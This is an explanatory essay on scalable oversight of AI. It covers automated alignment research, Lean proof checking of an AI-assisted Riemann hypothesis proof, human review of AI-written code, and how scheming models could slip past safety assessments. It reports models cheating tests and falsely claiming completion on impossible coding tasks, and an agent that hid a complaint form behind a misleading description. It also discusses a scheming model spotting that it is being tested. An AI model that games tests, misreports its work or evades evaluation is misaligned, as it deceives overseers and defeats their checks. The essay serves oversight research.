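Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. They found that strong models trained on labels from weaker models consistently outperformed those weaker models but usually fell well short of their own full ability. With a training method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks using labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2.

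### Results from automated researchers

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for better training methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers first spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work. They used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and one with 4 billion as the student, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

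Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, each copy got a vague starting direction, its own workspace, a forum shared with the others, and access to a server that scored its results. After five days and 800 combined hours, they reached 0.97 on a dataset of chat conversations, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison doesn't show that Claude did better work per hour, because two people working eight hours a day for a week would have spent only 112 hours.

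The Decoder reports that the gain then disappeared in production. One likely reason is that the agents could try many methods and keep the highest-scoring ones, so the winning method may have suited that dataset and those two small models unusually well. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic extends the approach to failures such as deception and sycophancy and scores the results on public benchmarks.

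Calculating the PGR for a task requires knowing which answers are correct. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers who train a model on easier tasks would have to predict how it will behave on harder ones. That prediction could be badly wrong, because models seem to behave worse as tasks get harder. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

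## When can a formal checker replace the human reader?

Related problems can only provide evidence that a mathematical solution is right, but a *proof assistant* can prove it. This program checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language, so people can know that the conclusion follows from the assumptions without reading the proof.

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, people had written some that human readers couldn't fully verify. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were still only 99% sure it was correct. In 2003, Hales started a project to check it by computer, which ran until 2014.

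### How a proof assistant works

Much recent work uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013 while at Microsoft. A theorem goes through Lean as follows:

1. Someone writes the *statement*, using exact definitions of every term in it.
2. A person or an AI system writes the *proof*, which may contain shortcuts such as an instruction to simplify both sides of an equation.
3. A large program called the elaborator expands the shortcuts into elementary steps.
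4. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.
5. A command lists the *axioms*, which are the assumptions the theorem uses without proof.

Nobody has to trust the author of the proof, because a mistake in step 2 or 3 only leads to a rejection in step 4. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out, an AI model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but an argument counts only if it passes the check.

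The list of axioms matters because an author can add new ones, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, rests on three standard axioms, one of which allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns of two other gaps. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will still accept everything that depends on that step, although the list of axioms will reveal the "sorry". Some commands also hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, so people have to trust a lot more code.

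### What a one-line theorem leaves to people

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```lean
theorem no_overdraft (balance cost : ℕ) : 0 ≤ balance - cost := Nat.zero_le _
```

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. The statement appears to mean that a purchase never takes an account below zero, whatever the balance and the cost. The kernel accepts the proof, which uses the fact that no natural number is negative.

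A bank would be wrong to rely on this statement. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and Lean's subtraction on them stops at 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. A customer who has £2 and spends £3 would appear to have nothing left, when they owe £1. If we replace ℕ with ℤ, which includes negative numbers, the statement becomes false. The kernel is correct in both cases, but someone still has to know how subtraction on ℕ works and notice that it isn't what the bank meant.

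A definition can also hide the problem. The American Institute of Mathematics has a list of open problems in Lean on which the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, takes up a single line:

```lean
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

The meaning of a formal proof about `RiemannHypothesis` depends on how that name is defined, and anyone could define it as 1 + 1 = 2. In 2025, a newcomer to the Lean community's forum announced a formal proof that his own condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, with no "sorry" (Lean's marker for an unproved step) in it. A reviewer in the thread (González, 2025, *MENTA v6*) soon pointed to a comment in the code that described its zeta function, the central object in the conjecture, as a stub, or placeholder.

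### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function, ζ(s), begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself has no finite value. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0 \text{ and } s \ne -2, -4, -6, \ldots, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where Re(s) is the real part of s. If he was right, prime numbers are spread very evenly. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating this number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

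On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and it came with a four-page note but no paper. In the note, Alpöge says he guided the work towards a simpler setting he understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He admits he hadn't mastered much of the mathematics.

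The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof the next day. In a joint statement quoted in Mint (2026), they expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches these questions to the checks that people ran. The table adds a question about axioms.

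| Question | What people found |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the conjecture? | The theorem uses the definition already in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 files compile without errors |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent comparison programs confirmed that it does |
| Does it rely on a bug in the kernel? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers all accept the proof |
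| Does it assume anything extra? | The five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms |

Human judgement matters most in checking that the formal statement matches the intended one. A careless author might define ζ(s) in Lean as the infinite sum alone. Lean assigns such a sum the value 0 wherever it doesn't converge, so this ζ would be zero at many points where the real one isn't, and anyone could "disprove" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they built the proper definition and the formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib. They did this before any proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit one. They also used the library to prove a known theorem about primes, which would probably have exposed a badly wrong definition.

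Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks. According to a summary in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is another way to catch a wrong definition. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, at first hit a limit on the number of steps in five files, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

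Using several checkers makes sense because Lean has had bugs, and a search over many possible proofs could stumble on a bug, just as evolved creatures stumbled on faults in their simulators. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. Formal proofs also show that con-leche and a related checker can't accept an incorrect proof. But adding checkers doesn't help if the statement is wrong, because they would all check the same statement.

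Lean files can run programs while they compile, so a malicious file could interfere with its own check, much as some of GenProg's patches did. To rule this out, the communities ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that contained no such programs.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks on his university's computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that nanoda found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the five theorems depend. The theorems include a generalised version of the hypothesis that covers a family of related functions.

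### A proof that nobody has understood

One person reading 200 lines an hour would need 85,000 hours to read 17 million lines, or about 42 years at 2,000 hours a year. Few people would learn much this way, since understanding a proof takes more than reading it. Alpöge's note also mentions a written version of more than 250,000 pages. He later said this was a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

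Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof as a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Reading them at the same speed would take 380 and 1,500 hours. The rewrite changed much of the argument but left the five statements unchanged, so nobody had to judge them again. Rubinstein ran the compact version through six kernels, and all accepted it. But ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the new code and that no mathematician had read it through when Anthropic published it.

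To explain the proof, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with help from AI models. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but doesn't yet fully prove any of them. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by 1 December others had posted accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, also written largely with AI, and that nobody had independently reviewed either in full. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution.

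A kernel's approval is largely enough for someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true. But mathematicians usually also want a proof to show why something is true and to give them ideas they can use elsewhere, and the kernel's approval does neither. AI researchers could lose understanding in the same way if results come faster than people can study them.

### When the code and the paper differ

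An explanation written by AI can also be wrong even if the formal proof is right. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and released both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If both are right, the result holds, but the argument in the paper could still be wrong because Lean's kernel never checked it.

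Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. They describe the task as harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no computer can solve in general. Their argument doesn't establish how often translations go wrong in practice.

Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture says that if we place n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. An AI-generated argument disproved this in May 2026, and nine mathematicians rewrote it in a form that others could read. A formal proof of 1.2 million lines, produced with human guidance, followed in July, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Mathematicians could learn from the rewritten argument, and the formal proof protected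 them against an error that all nine might have missed.

Most AI-generated mathematics gets much less attention than this. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, although Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, counts 719. OpenAI had formalised only some of them and acknowledged that the others could contain errors. Torres reports that in mid-November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the comparison and kernel tests on many of the results. If an expert needed 20 hours per manuscript, reading all 722 once would take over 14,000 hours. OpenAI also announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics, but withheld it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders couldn't check it.

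A proof by a human author can be just as hard to check without Lean. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Another expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. AI models also report errors that aren't there, so someone has to check these reports too.

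### Proofs about software

Formal checking also works for software, because program code has an exact meaning. Tests cover only some inputs and leave part of the intended behaviour unspecified, but a proof can cover every input. De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a file-compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every input. Microsoft has formally verified some of its encryption software. De Moura told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that proving a program correct used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas. AI could make it much cheaper.

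The difficulty is again in the statement. For a compression program, one obvious requirement is that compressing a file x and then decompressing it returns the original:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x$$

But a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets this requirement. We could add that the compressed file must be smaller, but no program can achieve this for every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones, so two files would end up with the same compressed version. The requirement would have to cover only the kinds of files that people store, and someone has to look at the files on people's computers to find out what those are.

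A proof about code also covers only what the formal model includes. Thompson's evolved circuit may have used the chip's power supply to pass signals between cells that had no other connection. Similarly, an encryption program with a correct proof could still leak a secret through its power use if the model leaves that out.

### Medical advice and policies

To prove that a patient should have laser eye surgery, someone would have to formalise what the patient wants and what surgery does to eyes like theirs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping glasses has a value of 0, successful surgery has a value of 10 and a serious complication has a value of −100. If p is the probability of a complication, surgery is better on average when

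$$10(1-p) - 100p > 0$$

which means when p is below about 9.1%. With p at 2%, surgery has an expected value of 7.8, and Lean could confirm that it follows from these assumptions that the patient should have it.

The advice could still be terrible. The 2% might come from a trial of patients with healthy corneas, while this patient's corneas are thin and the true risk is 12%, which makes the expected value −3.2. Or the patient may hardly mind wearing glasses and value successful surgery at only 1, in which case surgery isn't worth even a 2% risk. The proof would be valid in both cases, because the errors are in its assumptions.

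Formalising advice would at least force its author to state those assumptions. Mathematicians sometimes state results as assumptions when they haven't yet proved them in Lean. In late November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's result to other functions, using three extra axioms that stand for published theorems. Root.cz notes that someone still has to check that these axioms match the theorems. People could eventually replace each axiom with a formal proof, but they can't do the same for the 2% in the surgery example, because only the results of real operations can show whether it's right.

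For a policy, the model also has to include how people will react. Mehta mentions that researchers in France used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. The law sets out who should receive how much, so a proof can check the program's payments against those rules. A government might also want to prove that raising the benefit by £20 a week would lift 100,000 families out of poverty. A kernel could check the calculation for a given set of incomes and rents. If landlords then raised rents by £20 a week, the calculation would still be correct, but the families would be no better off.

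## Where does direct human checking stop being feasible?

People still have to judge most machine-generated work themselves, because a proof assistant can't verify a claim such as a patient's risk of complications being 2%. But a system may produce more than its reviewers can read. Hiring more reviewers helps with that, but not when nobody has the expertise to follow an argument or when the errors are of a kind that no reviewer looks for. Reviewers can also judge every study correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion because the studies all share a mistake. And some outcomes are too dangerous to bring about as a test, so an error may stay hidden until it causes harm.

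### Twice as many changes to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

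The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
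| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 after it. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, a much smaller increase than that in pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many as before without comment.

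Open-source AI projects show a similar change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared 224 organisations' projects in early 2024 with their projects up to June 2026. Where the study found no trace of AI, people still reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests, but their comments per 1,000 lines of code fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate. Where it found traces of AI, comments fell to 36% of that rate.

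Reviewers may have paid as much attention overall as before, even though they wrote fewer comments per line. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that larger amount of code, the rate would have fallen to 35% of its earlier level, close to what Bodkin and colleagues found for AI-assisted work. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which probably attract few comments.

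AI companies face the same problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as the 2021–2025 average. If reviewing code once took 10% of an engineer's week, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take 80%. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic now runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change.

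Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. These are individual remarks, and no leading AI company has published a measure of how well its staff understand the code their agents write.

### The mental effort of checking

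Someone who writes a program by hand knows why each part is there, but a reviewer has to work this out from the finished code. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers named understanding a code change as their main difficulty. When an AI agent wrote the code, the person who submitted it may not know the reasons either.

At the software company, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also got about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay may come more from understanding the changes than from fixing them. However, the company decided which pull requests to label, and the labelled ones may have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

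A reviewer with five hours a week for 20 changes can spend 15 minutes on each. With 40 changes, this falls to seven and a half minutes. If nearly all the changes turn out to be fine, skimming them seems reasonable, and automation bias makes the reviewer more likely to miss a faulty one.

Using AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. The experiments tested people learning something new, so they don't show that experts lose skills they already have.

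### What a random sample can find

If reviewers can't read everything, they can read a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of outputs is flawed and a reviewer notices a fraction d of the flaws. Each reading then finds a flaw with probability fd, and the chance that n readings find none is (1 − fd)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 5%, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - fd)} \approx \frac{3}{fd}$$

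If one output in 1,000 is flawed and a reviewer notices half the flaws, then n is 5,990. Reading that many outputs at 15 minutes each takes about 1,500 hours. The table gives n for other flaw rates, still assuming that the reviewer notices half the flaws.

| Flawed outputs | Outputs to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 6 million |

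If training has made flaws harder to see, so that the reviewer notices only one in 20, the number of solutions to review rises to about 60,000 when one in 1,000 is flawed.

Checking random samples works well for frequent faults because reviewers can quickly find an example, and one is often enough to trace the cause and fix all the other cases. If a model invents a citation in one report out of ten, reviewers may find one in an afternoon.

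A rare, severe fault may occur only once, so reviewers who check a sample can catch it only if the sample includes that output. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year, one of them would let an attacker into its systems, and a reviewer who reads that change has a 50% chance of noticing the problem. A random sample of 6,000 has a 60% chance of including the change, so reviewers would catch it only 30% of the time. Even if they read all 10,000, they would catch it only half the time.

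### Arguments and mistakes that reviewers don't recognise

Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who can't follow an argument at all. Bowkis and colleagues expect that methods for making vastly superhuman AI safe may rely on concepts people don't have, or on patterns an AI system has learned from huge amounts of data. A proof checker such as Lean's kernel could confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone understood it, but it couldn't confirm a prediction of how an AI system will behave. Bodkin and colleagues think AI systems could produce more work than reviewers can check long before the work becomes too difficult for them.

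Some errors are easy to understand but hard to notice, because people wouldn't make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent writing a test of whether another model hides its goals. The agent names the file `scheming_test.py`, from which the other model could infer that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check. Models can also recognise the author of a text from subtle clues, so the writing style might reveal the test even if the file had a harmless name.

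Review can raise the share of unfamiliar errors among those that remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a body of work has 50 errors of a human kind and 50 of an unfamiliar kind, and that reviewers catch 80% of the human kind and 10% of the unfamiliar kind. Ten human-like errors and 45 unfamiliar ones remain, so the unfamiliar share rises from 50% to 82%. A second round with the same catch rates would leave about two human-like errors and 41 unfamiliar ones. Because reviewers would find far fewer errors in the second round than in the first, they might conclude that the work was nearly clean, even though more than 40 errors remained.

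### Safety research by AI agents

Bowkis and colleagues apply these concerns to a plan for making future AI systems safe, in which each generation of AI agents helps research how to align the next. At each stage, the research goes into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

They argue that this assessment could be convincing but wrong even if none of the agents is scheming:

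1. Developers can't safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
2. Someone has to judge what these proxies show about the new system. This is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Agents that learn from human judgement pick up its flaws, and training for approval favours the errors that reviewers miss.
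4. The assessment combines many results that may share a mistake, which can make it overconfident.
5. The developers trust the assessment and release a dangerous system.

Human researchers make mistakes of judgement too, but agents can produce much more research, and copies of one model may repeat the same mistake throughout it.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a new system is scheming. Every study passes a safe system but also passes a scheming one half the time. If the system passes n independent studies, the odds that it is scheming are

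$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

Now suppose, as in the earlier example of ten papers, that every study relies on one theory with a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the studies pass every system. The odds become

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left(0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n\right)$$

The table converts these odds into probabilities.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming, independent studies | Chance of scheming, shared theory |
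|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | almost zero | 2.4% |

After ten studies, the chance of scheming is about 100 times higher if the studies all rely on the same theory than if they don't, and another 90 studies relying on that theory would hardly reduce it. Checking the theory would help far more. If new evidence lowered the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming after the original ten studies would be 0.27%.

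Researchers can do this only if they know what the studies have in common. It is easy to spot when two papers use the same technique, but errors can also come from training data that all the agents share or biases common to all the reviewers. Comparing papers in pairs may not be enough, because facts can be independent in pairs but not as a group. When two coins are tossed, for example, how the first lands, how the second lands, and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of these facts determine the third.

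Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. Developers would score these studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. This would give people less to read, but if the original papers all made the same mistake, an accurate summary would probably repeat it.

### Can later experiments correct the mistakes?

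Bowkis and colleagues argue that when AI agents do research, an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They accept that most fields can progress despite mistakes because later experiments expose them, though this works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

This reply is strongest for systems whose first serious failure would be irreversible. Developers can release weaker systems and fix what goes wrong. Bowkis and colleagues say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, partly because their intentions often appear in their written reasoning. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether lessons from weak systems will apply to strong ones. A test that worked on ten generations of systems could fail on the eleventh if that system were the first to detect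 that it was being tested.

Researchers who hoped a safety method would work are likely to look for a bug when it seems to fail, but less likely to when it seems to succeed. Errors that make a method look effective may therefore go uncorrected for longer than those that make it look ineffective.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people at AI companies understand the work they approve. A *comprehension audit* would go as follows:

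1. Independent auditors with access to the company's code and records choose a piece of work, either at random or because people seem to have reviewed it only lightly.
2. The auditors study it, then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, these people explain how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find files but not to answer questions.
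4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until its staff can show that they understand it.

At least one person has to understand each important part, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does.

In one of the paper's fictional examples, a team has built software that runs many training experiments and passes the best model on to other teams. When an auditor asks what happens if an experiment stops early, the team's leader says the software leaves it out of the ranking. The code actually fills in any missing scores with the median from completed experiments, so a failed experiment could rank first. The team fails the audit, although the code had passed its tests and people had reviewed every change.

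Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried these audits at an AI company. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This suggests that expecting an audit might make people more careful, but not that auditors can reliably tell who understands the work.

A proposed pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting preparation such as training the auditors and giving them access. If one piece of work in ten would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of including a failure. If only one in 100 would fail, a 90% chance would take 230 audits, or more than 10,000 hours of auditors' time at the same rate. A pilot that found no problems would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the staff understood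 their work or that the audits were ineffective.

The audits test whether people understand their work, not whether it is right. In another fictional example, an engineer excludes an odd result without a good reason but can explain what they did, and the team passes with advice to be more rigorous. The researchers behind ten studies could also all pass while relying on the same false theory. Auditors might hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access, so Bodkin and colleagues prefer mandatory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor.

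### Reading the riskiest changes first

He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Reviewers could then spend their time on changes to payments or security, for example.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, and reviewers can read 500 of them and notice half of the severe flaws in those they read. If they choose the 500 at random, they will catch about 2.5% of all severe flaws. If the company can identify 500 high-risk changes that contain 80% of the severe flaws, reading those will catch 40%.

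This works only if the company identifies the risky changes correctly. The agent that hid the complaint form described its edit as "tidy up menu", so a company should judge risk by what a change affects, not by how an agent describes it. Reviewers could also spend 50 of their 500 readings on random low-risk changes. They would catch about 36% of severe flaws instead of 40%, but they might find that the company's definition of "high-risk" missed something important.

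The changes that seem to need the most review don't always get it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by humans and AI received no explicit review before they were closed. Such pull requests from developers who didn't own the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members' work.

Choosing what to read is harder for research than for code. An agent could select the few studies that matter most to a safety assessment, but people would then have to trust its judgement.

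### Releasing more slowly

Companies could also slow down until their reviewers catch up. Scientific American quotes Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Delaying each release isn't enough if agents produce changes faster than reviewers can read them. If agents produce 300 changes a week and reviewers can read 200, the backlog grows by 100 a week, and the company has to make fewer changes, find more reviewers or release some work unread.

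Waiting helps more when faults appear in use. A company can release a product to a small group first and watch for problems. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a trial with 30,000 users has a 95% chance. This approach assumes that the trial resembles wider use and that any harm to trial users is tolerable, which may not be true of a powerful AI system.

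Slowing down also makes people wait longer for useful products, and a cautious company may lose customers to a less cautious one. Bodkin and colleagues mention proposals for rules that would apply to every company, such as a compulsory delay before using a new model for AI research. They give no evidence on how many mistakes the extra time would catch.

### The case against requiring full understanding

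People already rely on software they have never read, including the compilers that turn their programs into machine instructions. Requiring someone to understand every change could take a lot of time and prevent few serious mistakes. At the software company, having one person spend 30 minutes reviewing each pull request would take about 22 hours a month for every active developer, up from 11 before the increase.

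The company's quality measures somewhat support a less strict rule. As human review declined, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that the code was equally good. People undo only the mistakes they notice, and they may notice fewer when they read less code. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, and it isn't clear from the data whether the extra fixes were for old code or new AI-written code. None of these measures would reveal an undiscovered security hole.

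AI reviewers could do more of the reading. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be good enough to replace human understanding in AI research. Their objection is stronger where mistakes are harder to undo. A company can restore a complaint form within minutes of learning that it has moved, so it may be reasonable to leave most website edits to tests and automated reviewers. It can't undo the harm from a dangerous AI system as easily, and a low rate of reversed changes in ordinary software is weak evidence about that risk.
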